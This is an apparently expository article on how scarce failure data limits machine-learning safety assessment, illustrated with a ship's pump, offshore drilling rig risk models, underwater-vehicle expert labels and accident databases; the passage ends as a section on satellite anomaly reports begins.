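# Data scarcity in machine-learning safety assessment: collecting failure data and transferring it between systems

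## Why failure data is scarce and what a learned model needs it for

Machine-learning safety assessment uses models trained on recorded data to estimate how likely an engineered system is to fail, or to warn operators that a failure is coming. Engineers have built such models for drilling rigs, satellites, power plants, disk drives and cars, and more recently for AI systems. A model learns what a failure looks like from examples, and nearly all of these models have too few, because the systems whose failure would do the most harm are designed, inspected and maintained so that they almost never fail. A system may produce gigabytes of records of normal operation but only a dozen failures, or none.

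Engineers have two broad ways of dealing with scarce failure data. They can collect more failures by watching more machines for longer, keeping better incident records, breaking equipment on purpose or simulating failures. They can also transfer data from a system that has failed often enough to one that has not. However, the collected failures may not resemble the ones that matter, and transferred data comes from a machine that differs from the target in ways nobody has fully listed.

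### Terms, with a pump as the example

A pump that pushes cooling water through a ship's engine has failed when it stops delivering the required flow. Electropedia's *failure* (2015), in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as "loss of ability to perform as required" and treats a failure as an event. A fault is a state, but standards define it differently. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines it as an inability to perform because of something internal, so a pump with a worn bearing that still delivers full flow has no fault. In its vocabulary for machine monitoring, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2004) defines a fault as a condition in which a part degrades or behaves abnormally, and which may lead to failure, so the worn bearing is a fault. Predicting failures requires the second meaning, because the aim is to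 detect the worn bearing while the pump still runs. *Fault* here therefore means a defect or damaged state that may lead to a failure.

The number of recorded failures also depends on how failure is defined. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) uses "failure" only for a permanent loss of function and classifies faults by their alarms. A blocking fault stops operation and requires immediate repair, while a non-blocking fault sets off an intermittent alarm that a technician acknowledges as the system keeps running. A pump that trips, is reset and runs again has failed by the electrotechnical definition but arguably not by the nuclear one, so two operators with identical pumps can report different failure rates.

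An anomaly is any departure from normal behaviour, harmful or not. An engine's seawater pump, for instance, may run hot because the sea is warm. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (Xu and Saleh, 2020) distinguishes point anomalies, which are readings that are odd on their own, from contextual anomalies, which are odd only given their surroundings. For example, half flow from the pump is normal when the engine idles but worrying at full load.

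A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. For example, the flow drops and the engine temperature climbs towards its limit, but someone opens a bypass in time. The University of Utah's *A near miss*, a safety notice that repeats the definition used by the US workplace-safety agency OSHA and the National Safety Council, argues that warnings or near misses came before most serious losses. But many near misses may not lead to an accident, so a count of them can give an accident rate only if we know how often they do.

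Exposure is how much a system ran while its failures were counted, measured in hours, miles, demands or test runs. Three pump failures in 3,000 hours indicate a bad pump, but three in 3 million hours indicate a very good one, so a failure rate can't be calculated from a file that omits the hours.

A label is the recorded answer attached to a piece of data, such as "normal" or "faulty". Supervised learning estimates a function from readings to labels, so it needs labelled examples. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in the readings alone. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Xu and Saleh say its potential is barely tapped in reliability work, where unlabelled data is plentiful but labelled failures are expensive and slow to gather.

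### What the failures are for

Developers use failure data to train a model, to set its alarm threshold, and to measure how many failures the finished model misses.

The most obvious use of failure data is training. A classifier, which sorts readings into "normal" and "faulty", fits its parameters to labelled examples of both. So does a risk model, which estimates the probability or severity of a future failure. The examples also have to suit the task. *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Log-based Failure Prediction* (Hadadi, Dawes and colleagues, 2024) separates three tasks in the analysis of logs, the running text records that software writes. Anomaly detection flags a stretch of log that looks wrong, failure detection flags one that contains a failure, and failure prediction flags one that comes before a failure. Lines that each look normal may together signal a coming failure,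 while an odd-looking stretch may not lead to one. Data labelled for anomalies is therefore unsuitable for training a failure predictor, and Hadadi and colleagues expect using it to give inaccurate and misleading results. A maintenance file that records the hour of each pump breakdown is adequate for detection. To use it for prediction, someone first has to decide which earlier hours to label as leading up to the breakdown, often without clear evidence.

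An anomaly detector can be trained without failure data because it learns only normal behaviour. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) also uses failure-free data to tune the detector. The researchers trained a detector called PREVENT on failure-free simulated runs of a ship system, supplied by the shipbuilder Fincantieri. A parameter, sigma, controls how far a reading has to stray before the detector flags it. The researchers raised sigma across four failure-free runs and looked for the point beyond which raising it further removed few more false alarms. They then tried eight faulty scenarios, also from Fincantieri, and counted any alarm before the fault began as false. False alarms dropped sharply at a sigma of 4.5, in line with the failure-free runs.

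Normal data is enough to estimate the false alarms at each threshold setting, but not the detections. Raising sigma also suppresses or delays some true alarms, and counting those requires failure data. The researchers needed the eight faulty scenarios to count PREVENT's failure predictions at each value of sigma. A detector trained without failures still needs them to choose its threshold well and to estimate what it misses.

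*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, discusses this gap at greater length for novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. These detectors compare a network's internal representation of a new input with its representations of known inputs. Deep networks tend to represent only the aspects of the data that their training task required, so an input that is new in some other respect goes unflagged. For example, if every pump in the training data ran at the same speed, the network may not represent speed, and the detector would then miss a fault that appears as a slow drift in speed.

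Testing a system on novel inputs is also difficult, because engineers who manage to collect such inputs usually want to train on them, after which the inputs are no longer novel. The National Academies suggest holding some back for testing, but point out that the resulting error estimate is valid only if the known novel inputs are representative of future ones. Nobody can check that before the system goes into service.

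### Why so few failures are on record

Failure data is scarce in good part because systems are designed to be reliable, and maintenance prevents many of the remaining failures. When operators replace a working pump on schedule, its failure time is censored, meaning the record shows that the pump lasted at least until it was replaced, but not when it would have failed.

Suppose a fleet has ten pumps. One fails after 5,000 hours, and the crew replaces the other nine, still working, at 8,000 hours. An analyst who keeps only the failure concludes that pumps last 5,000 hours. One who counts every removal as a failure gets ten failures in 77,000 hours, or one per 7,700. If the failure rate is constant, the correct estimate is one failure per 77,000 hours, but it applies only up to 8,000 hours of use. If bearings start to wear out at 10,000 hours, the fleet's records can't show it, and a manager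 who extends the replacement interval past that point to save money would discover the problem only when pumps failed.

Running machines until they break would supply the missing failure data, but it would destroy the machines. That is tolerable for a pump but unacceptable for an aircraft or a drilling rig, and even on a test bench engineers prefer to stop before causing real damage.

Failure data can be scarce even where failures are common. In *Marine Engine Fault Dataset*, Bahoo Toroody, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) report that machinery failures make up more than half of shipping incidents in recent annual records, yet there is hardly any public data on ship engine failures. The reasons they give are largely commercial and legal. Shipowners, operators, manufacturers and service firms each hold part of the data, and they worry about confidentiality, liability and cybersecurity. Other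 industries have published more. One overview lists more than 90 public datasets on machine condition, but they are concentrated in a few areas such as bearings, batteries and aircraft engines. Researchers working on marine gas turbines have had to test their algorithms on a NASA simulation of aircraft engines, which differ from marine machinery in use and operating conditions. The National Academies likewise find few public datasets, covering very few applications, for systems in which machine learning itself performs a safety-critical function.

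Labelling failure data also takes experts' time. A vibration trace does not show its cause, so someone who knows pumps has to look at it, read the repair notes and decide whether the bearing was failing or the sensor had worked loose. Experts disagree on these decisions, and wrong labels make the model trained on them worse. Bahoo Toroody and colleagues note that good data for predicting remaining life should follow a machine until it fails, with consistent fault labels throughout, and that few industries have such data.

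### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when failures are rare enough. Cut the pump's record into windows of equal length and suppose that one window in 10,000 contains a failure. The detector catches 99% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the normal windows. In a million windows the counts are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
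| Failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Recall is the share of real failures that raise an alarm, here 99 out of 100. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%. In general, with a failure share π, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The F-score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. For this detector it is about 0.02. Accuracy, the share of all windows judged correctly, is close to useless for rare failures. This detector's accuracy is 99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99.99%.

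If each window is an hour, the pump fails about once every fourteen months, and the crew gets a false alarm about every four days. For half of the pump's alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The crew may tolerate the 1% rate from one pump, but a spacecraft sends down thousands of measurements, and Xu and Saleh warn that even a small false-alarm rate then produces enough alarms to overwhelm the operators whose workload the detector was meant to reduce.

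The formula also explains why a detector's precision on one dataset doesn't carry over well to another with a different proportion of failures. The same detector has a precision of 99% on a dataset in which half of the windows contain failures, a proportion researchers often arrange for convenience.

The same imbalance affects training, because most learning algorithms minimise the average error over all the examples, and one failure in 10,000 barely changes the average. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. They recommend listing the scenarios a system will encounter, setting a separate accuracy target for each, and weighting errors by the harm they do. These measures help when the data include a few dozen examples of a failure, but they don't produce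 examples of failures missing from the data.

### Showing that a failure rate is low

Suppose the pump has completed n independent trials without failing. If its failure probability per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this approximation to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can claim, at 95% confidence, a complication risk below about 3%.

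The rule also works for hours instead of trials, provided the failure rate is constant. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, which is about 340 years for one pump or three and a half years for a hundred pumps. Any failure during the test increases the hours required. *CORE-RL* (2026) tabulates this effect for a controller trained by trial and error in a simulated task. Certifying a failure probability below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

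The same arithmetic applies to testing a detector, with each failure as a trial. A detector that caught eight failures out of eight could still, at 95% confidence, be missing up to 31% of them. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. Most safety-critical systems have no such collection of failures, so measuring misses is usually the hardest need to meet. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also warns that if engineers choose the detector's alarm threshold after seeing the test results, the reliability estimate may be too optimistic, because they have used the same data to set the threshold and to evaluate it.

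The strictest reliability requirements would take too long to verify by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. That means an average of about ten billion hours between failures. With ten copies of the system on test, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. The paper also examines whether engineers could test the software, repair each bug and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 bugs had to be removed before the software was reliable enough, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. These estimates assume a constant failure probability per input; if it varies over time, more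 testing is necessary.

Proof can replace some of the testing. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, start from the same 3/n rule, by which showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. If a logical solver can prove that the program behaves correctly on all inputs except a region that comes up one time in a thousand, the tester only has to sample that region, and three million runs are enough. The method requires knowing exactly how often each input occurs in use, and it requires a program that a solver can reason about. A pump has no source code for a solver to analyze, and for neural networks, the National Academies report that current verification methods are orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use.

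### Ways of getting more data

Monitoring is the simplest way to collect failure data. Sensors on working machines record flow, temperature and vibration. The data come from real operating conditions, but engineers have to wait for failures to happen. In incident logging, people report each failure or near miss on a standard form, with its cause and the repair. Logging can cover a whole industry over decades, though the reports often omit exposure, including the hours of operation without a failure. Dataset building means gathering existing scattered records, converting them to one format and labelling them.

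Engineers can also provoke failures, as Bahoo Toroody and colleagues did on a three-cylinder marine diesel engine at a Japanese research institute. They gradually covered the air filter with tape, welded shut one or two holes of a fuel nozzle, and partly closed a valve in the exhaust to imitate a worn turbine. They also imitated cavitation in the cooling-water pump, which is similar to the pump in the example above. In cavitation, vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse, which wears away the pump. To avoid destroying it, they injected compressed air on the suction side instead. The pressure dropped and the signals became unstable, much as in real cavitation. Before each test, the engine ran for about an hour without faults to give each record its own baseline.

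This produces the symptoms of a fault on one engine, without the slow damage that would accompany it at sea. Bahoo Toroody and colleagues offer the data as a benchmark, not as a substitute for field data.

Simulation can produce as many failures as researchers choose to compute. Hadadi and colleagues generated 360 artificial log datasets to vary the dataset size and the share of failures. Their best model predicted failures with high accuracy when the dataset size was above 350 or when failures made up more than 7.5% of it. Few real systems produce such a high share of failures; in the pump example it was 0.01%. Researchers who provoke or simulate failures also decide how many there will be, so a model may learn from the data what a failure looks like, but it can't learn how often to expect one.

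### Borrowing from another system

Transfer means using data or a model from one system, the source, to improve predictions on another, the target. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) motivates this by arguing that training a separate model for each machine is often unrealistic because each has too few failures of its own.

The obstacle is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three causes: training data that covers only some operating conditions, simulated data that doesn't match reality, and rare situations that become more common. For transfer between machines, it helps to identify exactly what differs.

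The sensors may also differ between systems. A second pump can have its vibration sensor on the casing instead of the bearing, so the same fault produces a different signal. This problem is well documented in medicine. The National Academies report that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. In principle, sensor differences are the easiest to correct, because engineers can run both sensors together on one healthy pump and work out a conversion.

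Operating conditions may differ too. One pump may run at constant load in cold water while the other starts and stops all day in a warm harbour. Even a small change in conditions can make a learned model perform badly. The National Academies describe racing drones whose learned controller beat a champion human pilot but lost easily to human pilots after slight changes to the track. Some methods transform the readings from two machines so that they match, but they have to do this without removing the signs of a fault.

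It is a worse problem when the source and target systems fail in different ways. If the source pumps failed because of worn bearings and the target pump is most likely to fail at its seal, converting the readings won't help, because the source data contains no failing seals.

Finally, the source and target may fail at different rates. Arithmetic can correct the model's predictions for this, provided that both failures and normal running look the same on the two machines. The correction multiplies the model's odds of failure by the odds of failure on the target and divides by the odds on the source. Say 10% of the training windows contained failures, and the model puts the probability of failure in some window at 50%. On a target where one window in 10,000 contains a failure, the corrected probability is 0.09%. Without the correction, an operator might shut down a healthy pump. The correction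 requires an estimate of the target's own failure rate, and the target may have too few recorded failures to provide one. Pooling, which estimates the rates of several systems together, is one way to get it.

Transfer can also make predictions on the target worse than they would be without the borrowed data, which is called negative transfer. Suppose that strong vibration always meant a failing bearing on the source pumps, while the target vibrates strongly whenever it changes speed. A model built on the source would raise an alarm at every change of speed, and the crew might have done better with a simple limit on bearing temperature. Detecting negative transfer requires comparing predictions with and without the borrowed data on failures of the target, but the lack of those failures was the reason for borrowing. Published results are also a poor guide to how often it happens. Xu and Saleh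 point out that adding unlabelled data in semi-supervised learning can make a model worse if its assumptions fail, but that such cases rarely appear in print because journals favour positive results. There is little reason to think that transfer is different.

### Extrapolating past the worst reading on record

When a system has never failed, its records may still contain readings taken when it was partway to failure. Engineers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to estimate the chance of values larger than any they have seen. They need a measured quantity that grows as failure approaches, such as the pump's vibration, and the level at which the pump would fail.

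The peaks-over-threshold method starts by choosing a high threshold u and throwing away every reading below it. What remains are the excesses, the amounts by which readings went over u. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the bulk of the data looks like. The probability that a reading X exceeds some level x above u is then

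P(X > x) ≈ ζ · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where ζ is the share of all readings that exceed u, σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. With ξ at zero the bracketed term becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), an exponential decline. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, with extreme values less rare, and a negative ξ means that the values have an upper limit. The analyst estimates σ and ξ from the excesses.

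Suppose the pump's hourly peak vibration exceeds 6 millimetres per second in 1% of hours, σ is 0.5, and the pump fails at 10. If ξ is 0, the formula gives one failure-level vibration in about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. If ξ is 0.2, it gives one in about 12,000 hours, or sixteen months. If ξ is −0.2, vibration can never exceed 8.5, so the pump cannot fail this way. The hundred or so excesses from 10,000 hours of running are often too few to distinguish these three values of ξ. The analyst should therefore report the whole range of results, which may be too wide to support a decision.

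The threshold is also hard to choose. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary readings that do not follow the Pareto curve, but raising it too far leaves almost no readings to fit. High readings come in clusters because one rough hour tends to follow another, so analysts usually keep only the peak of each cluster to avoid counting one episode several times.

The most important assumption is that the tail beyond the largest reading continues in the same form as the tail below it. There is often a physical reason to expect this for waves, floods and wind loads, but there may be none for a pump. At 8 millimetres per second, a loosened bolt could let the shaft strike the casing, and the vibration would then jump to a level that destroys the pump. Readings below 8 would show no sign of this, so the curve would fit them just as well as if the bolt could not loosen.

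## An offshore drilling rig: a learned risk model with few accidents to learn from

While engineers extrapolate from one or two readings on a pump, a drilling rig has many indirect signs of trouble, such as thruster faults, sensor faults and gaps in crew training. A risk model could in principle learn how these together affect the chance of an accident, but rigs have few serious accidents to learn from. Researchers have instead used simulated risk figures, experts' estimates and records of accidents at other sites.

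### How a rig drives off its well

A semi-submersible rig floats above its well, and a long pipe called the riser connects it to the wellhead on the seabed. The blowout preventer, which can seal the well, sits on top of the wellhead. Some rigs have no anchors and rely on dynamic positioning, in which a computer uses satellite and underwater acoustic position signals to control thrusters that hold the rig in place. If the rig moves too far, the riser leans past its limit and can damage the wellhead or the blowout preventer. Keeping the riser within its limit is harder in shallow water because the same movement makes it lean more. If the rig moves 20 metres, a straight riser leans by about 6 degrees in 200 metres of water, but by only about half a degree in 2,000 metres.

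In a drive-off, the rig's thrusters push it the wrong way. Alarms prompt the operator to stop the thrusters and start an emergency disconnect, which releases the riser from the blowout preventer. If the manual disconnect fails, an automatic one starts when the rig reaches its ultimate position limit. Paltrinieri, Massaiu and Matteini (2016) analyse why the operator might fail, considering stress, lack of time and inexperience with such a rare event.

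The rig West Mira lost position while drilling on 3 March 2020. The lower end of its riser disconnected automatically and the rig moved off the well. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, the PSA, investigated this incident and a similar one on the West Hercules in 2019. But training a model of wellhead damage requires examples in which the disconnect failed or came too late, and those are even rarer than losses of position.

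### A neural network trained on simulated risk

*Learning about risk* (2019) proposes a deep neural network that classifies the risk of wellhead damage in the drive-off scenario as rising or falling. Its inputs are indicators of how well the rig's equipment and crew are performing. They include the number of thruster control failures in the last three months, failures of the sensors that monitor the thrusters, the operator's hours in a simulator, and the share of time with more than one operator on watch.

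Paltrinieri, Comfort and Reniers (2019) simulated 30 years of indicator values rather than recording them on a rig, according to their dataset description, *Data for: Learning about risk*. The technical indicators followed a bathtub curve, in which equipment fails often when new, seldom in mid-life and often again as it wears out. The researchers used expert judgement to set the trends for the other indicators. They then converted each indicator to its rate of change and labelled each record by whether the frequency of wellhead damage was rising or falling. That frequency was also simulated, so none of the labels came from an accident.

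The dataset has 239 records, of which 160 went into training and 79 into testing. *Learning about risk* reports reasonable accuracy for the network, but cautions that anyone using it for safety decisions should take its limitations into account.

*Meta-learning for Safety Management* (Paltrinieri, Patriarca and colleagues, 2020) gives detailed results for a simpler model, a linear classifier that uses only a weighted sum of the indicators, on a split of the same size. It classified 65 of the 79 test records correctly (82.3%), detecting 39 of 43 rises in risk and giving 10 false warnings. Always predicting a rise would have been right 54% of the time, so the classifier learned something from the data. With so few test records, however, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 72% to 89%.

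Even that interval is valid only if the records are independent. If the 239 records are evenly spaced, they are about six weeks apart, so the three-month counts behind neighbouring records overlap by about half. With a random split, the training set would include records close in time to the test records, which would make the test easier than predicting a new period.

The larger problem is that the 82.3% measures only how often the classifier agreed with a simulation about the direction of change in risk. A rise from one in a million to two in a million gets the same label as a rise from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. The figure does not measure how often the simulation is right about real rigs.

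### Can the model find a hazard that the simulation left out?

A skilled operator who knows that corrosion can rupture a vessel treats the next corroded vessel as dangerous, and can extend the lesson to a different kind of corrosion without waiting for another rupture. Paltrinieri and Patriarca's team wants a model to learn risk from indicators in the same way. The usual method combines indicators through a hierarchy of weighted safety barriers to estimate how likely the barriers are to fail. In an earlier analysis of drive-off, this hierarchy was tangled and the choice of weights unclear, so the team suggests letting the model learn directly how the indicators relate to risk.

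But the operator's experience includes ruptures, or at least reports of them. The drive-off model has only simulated frequencies, and someone had to decide how those depend on the indicators before the model could be trained. Suppose the simulation computes the frequency of wellhead damage from thruster faults and operator training alone, while on real rigs faults in the power supply double it. If no indicator tracks the power supply, the model gives the same prediction for two rigs that differ only in power faults. If an indicator does track it, the result is arguably worse, because the model learns from the training data that power faults make no difference. More simulated records would only reinforce this error, and the model could score 100% on the test while still missing the hazard.

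The power supply is a realistic example. In *Risk Analysis of DP Incidents during Drilling Operations*, Sanchez-Varela, Boullosa-Falces and colleagues ranked the causes of real positioning incidents by how often they occurred and how much they would cost, and found that power failures carried the most risk. The drive-off scenario assumes thrusters that push the wrong way, and none of the six example indicators in the 2020 paper concerns the power supply. A model of one scenario need not cover every other, but a rig manager who watched only this model could see the estimated risk fall while the generators deteriorated.

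A model trained on simulated labels can still be useful. It may approximate a slow calculation quickly, show that a few indicators account for most of the result, or expose a consequence of the simulation's assumptions that its builders had not noticed. These results describe the simulation, and they apply to a real rig only as far as the simulation matches it.

### Choosing the warning threshold

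The 2020 paper is mainly about how to set up a learned risk model so that it also works in conditions it was not trained on. Paltrinieri and colleagues treat this as meta-learning, in which the developer searches for the configuration that performs best across many datasets, including future ones. In practice, they vary one setting on one dataset. The classifier gives each record a probability that risk is rising, and the setting is the threshold above which it issues a warning.

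They argue that the choice should depend on what the model predicts. Major accidents are rare and a missed one is very costly, so recall should come first. Rises and falls in risk are both common, and a single missed rise matters less, so here they prefer accuracy and precision. To express the preference they use a weighted version of the F-score,

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where P is precision and R is recall. A β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more to precision. They choose a threshold of 0.6 because it ties for the highest accuracy and has the highest F_1.5, which they call precision-oriented. By their own definition, F_1.5 favours recall.

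The accuracy and F-scores they publish are enough to work out the number of warnings at each threshold:

| Listed threshold | Rises caught, of 43 | False warnings, of 36 falls | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 11 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 43 | 22 | 66% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore lowered precision slightly, although the aim was to increase it. F_0.5, the measure that favours precision, is highest at a threshold of 0.2. The listed thresholds also seem to be reversed, because warnings increase with the threshold when they should decrease.

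Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 give different results on only two of the 79 records, where one threshold catches one more rise but gives one more false warning. The researchers chose the threshold using the test records, so the results may be too optimistic. Using a separate set of simulated records would fix that, but it would not help with unfamiliar hazards, because those records would come from the same simulation. The researchers acknowledge that a risk model can be tested only in hindsight, after an accident has or has not happened.

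### Experts' estimates as labels

Another way to make up for scarce accident data is to ask experts how likely a real fault was to lead to an accident. *Subjective Machines* (Brito and colleagues, 2022) does this for autonomous underwater vehicles, which can be lost under ice with no chance of recovery. The faults came from the logs of two vehicles, the large Autosub 3 and the much smaller Remus 100. One fault involved a recovery float that came loose and wrapped its line around the propeller. For each fault, experts estimated the probability that it would lead to losing the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, in sea ice and under an ice shelf.

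The experts disagreed consistently. If a vehicle surfaced without power and couldn't communicate, for example, some expected it to drift onto rocks, while others expected a sandy beach and a safe recovery. The organisers therefore grouped the experts into pessimists and optimists and combined the estimates within each group. The researchers then kept only the 100 faults that every expert had assessed with reasonable confidence. Each fault had a label for each of four environments and two groups, giving 800 labelled cases.

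The risk model received the written description of the fault, the distance travelled, the environment, the vehicle and the group of experts. A language model trained on a large body of other text converted the description into numbers, so the risk model did not have to learn English from 100 short descriptions. To test it on new faults, the researchers removed all eight cases of one fault, trained on the rest, predicted the missing cases and repeated this for every fault. In an easier test, they removed one case at a time, leaving the other seven for the same fault in the training data.

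The best combination had a root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) of between 0.10 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the probability being estimated. For Autosub 3 under an ice shelf, the pessimists' median probability of loss was 0.542, and an error of 0.1 would rarely change a decision. The same error is twenty times the optimists' median of 0.005.

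For one fault, a flooded GPS antenna, the optimists put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 0.105 and the pessimists put it at 0.222. With the whole fault held out, the model predicted 0.065 and 0.192, which is fairly close. In the supposedly easier test, it predicted 0.0185 and 0.443, about a sixth of the optimists' estimate and twice the pessimists'. *Subjective Machines* describes these as good predictions, which seems generous for the second pair.

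The paper also converts the estimates into curves showing how likely a vehicle is to survive a given distance, and finds no statistically significant difference between the model's curves and the experts'. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the test seems poorly suited to comparing two calculated curves. It is a chi-squared test with 38 degrees of freedom, so two samples from the same distribution should give a statistic averaging about 38, but the reported values are all below 4.

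Both comparisons measure agreement with experts, not with losses. *On the reliability of expert's assessments for autonomous underwater vehicle risk* (Brito, 2018) compared experts' estimates with later events on 16 missions of another vehicle, the Nereid-UI. The pessimists' estimates were statistically compatible with the risk observed on those missions, and the optimists' were not. If the same holds for Autosub 3 and Remus 100, half of the 800 labels are too low, and a model that reproduces them perfectly will also underestimate the risk. This support for the pessimists is limited, because even 16 missions without a loss would be consistent with a risk of up to 17% per mission at 95% confidence.

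Expert labels have a clear advantage over the simulated drive-off labels because they are based on faults that really happened. An expert reading about the loose float can consider a chain of events that nobody had put into a formula. Still, all the experts identified the same further dangers for each fault and differed only in how severe they expected the consequences to be. A danger none of them thought of would be missing from every label.

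### Accidents from other sites

The labels in accident databases come from real events rather than imagined scenarios. In *Learning from major accidents*, Tamascelli, Solini and colleagues (2022) used MHIDAS, a British database of incidents with hazardous materials, which closed in the early 2000s. They trained models on 7,100 events and tested them on 1,872. The models predicted how many people an accident killed or injured, in bands such as 1 to 10 or 100 to 1,000, from inputs that included the substance, the quantity released, the type of equipment, the cause and the population density.

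Even with thousands of accidents, the worst ones were scarce. The test data contained seven events with 100 to 1,000 deaths, and the better models found two of them. Accuracy was as misleading here as in the pump example, because it rose with severity while the models generally became worse at finding severe events.

The models' results on ammonia accidents show how much the mix of records matters. The training data contained only 14 ammonia accidents that had killed between one and ten people, while the much smaller test set contained 29, and two of the three models recognised just 4 of those 29. Ammonia made up about 2% of the training events and 8% of the test events, a distribution shift inside a single database. The models also did worse on events with four or more missing entries. MHIDAS drew on newspapers and other public sources, which often omit the technical cause.

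Some deaths were probably unpredictable from the fields available. In one test event, crude oil leaked from a pipeline and killed someone without catching fire. Only two of the 112 unignited crude-oil releases in the training data were fatal, and sabotage caused both. Predicting no deaths was therefore sensible, and the record does not explain why this leak was fatal.

Unlike the drive-off model, these models estimate how bad an accident will be once it has begun, and one of their inputs is the number of people evacuated. They cannot estimate how likely an accident is, because the database has no entries for plants that ran without one. *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Dynamic Risk Management in the Chemical Industry* (Tamascelli, 2024) is a doctoral thesis that includes this work and uses alarm and process data for other tasks, such as monitoring safety barriers. It lists rare classes,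 data quality and the difficulty of stating a prediction's uncertainty among the remaining problems.

### Why equipment records do not supply the labels

The oil and gas industry has failure data with exposure. OREDA, a project run by a group of oil companies, keeps a shared database of equipment failures, mostly offshore. An older count on its website lists 17,000 pieces of equipment on 278 installations, with 39,000 failure records and 73,000 maintenance records. Inventory records describe each item's design and operating conditions. Failure records give the date, the cause, the effect and how the item failed, and maintenance records describe the repairs. The project pools these data across installations and publishes failure rates for each class of equipment in a handbook.

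The rates apply mainly to the middle of a piece of equipment's life. According to OREDA's 2015 handbook, the data for equipment above the waterline typically cover two to four years of operation and usually leave out early failures. The data therefore could not have confirmed the start of the bathtub curve in the drive-off simulation, and they may include little about the wear at its end.

A more basic difficulty is that OREDA records what happened to the equipment, not to the rig. *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection* (Eisinger and Clavé, 2018) explains that a failure is critical if the item immediately and completely loses its function, regardless of the system around it. A failed thruster is thus a critical failure even if the remaining thrusters hold the rig in place. Conversely, OREDA does not count a shutdown as a failure if nobody finds a physical fault and no maintenance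 follows. If a false position signal made working thrusters push the rig off its well, there might be no equipment failure to record.

Calculating an accident frequency from equipment failure rates requires a model of how failures combine. Suppose a rig has a drive-off once in 100 years, the manual disconnect fails one time in 10 and the automatic disconnect fails one time in 100. If the two fail independently, the wellhead is at risk once in 100,000 years. But both have to release the same connector. If every failure of the automatic disconnect comes from a jammed connector, the manual one fails too, and the figure becomes once in 10,000 years. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so equipment records that give only the rates don't show which figure is right.

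### Testing against real incidents

Positioning incidents are more common than wellhead accidents. In *Prediction of Loss of Position during Dynamic Positioning Drilling Operations*, Sanchez-Varela, Boullosa-Falces and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, on 42 drilling incidents from 2011 to 2015. Loss of position was more likely in shallow water, in bad weather and with more of the generators running. The model fitted these incidents very well, but fitting 42 known cases is much easier than predicting new ones. Because the data included only incidents, the model can't estimate the chance of losing position on an ordinary day.

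In a later study, *Analysis of Human-Related Incidents during Dynamic Positioning Operations*, Sanchez-Varela, Boullosa-Falces and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar model to part of a set of 62 incidents involving human error and checked the results on a separate control sample. This is closer to a proper test because it uses real events, although they are again all incidents.

Each year, the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) collects incident reports from vessels with dynamic positioning, including many that do not drill. By 18 December, IMCA had counted 227 events for the year, 67 of them serious enough to class as incidents, according to its *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025). The main cause was thrusters and propulsion in 60 events and power in 44. Human error was the main cause of only 12 but a secondary cause of 35, which gives some support to including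 crew indicators in a risk model. The summary gives no measure of exposure, such as operating hours.

Testing the drive-off model on such incidents would require the indicator values for the three months before each one, and for comparable months without an incident. IMCA removes vessel, client and operational details from the case studies it publishes to keep companies anonymous. An outside researcher therefore can't match an incident to the crew's simulator hours or the rig's earlier thruster faults, though the company that operates the rig could.

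## Satellites: turning operators' anomaly reports into training data

Like a company that operates its own rig, the European Space Agency (ESA) could match incident reports to its own records. It had years of telemetry (the measurements and status signals a satellite sends to the ground) and the reports its engineers filed when something went wrong. In an 18-month project with Airbus and the Polish company KP Labs, ESA combined the two into a public dataset.

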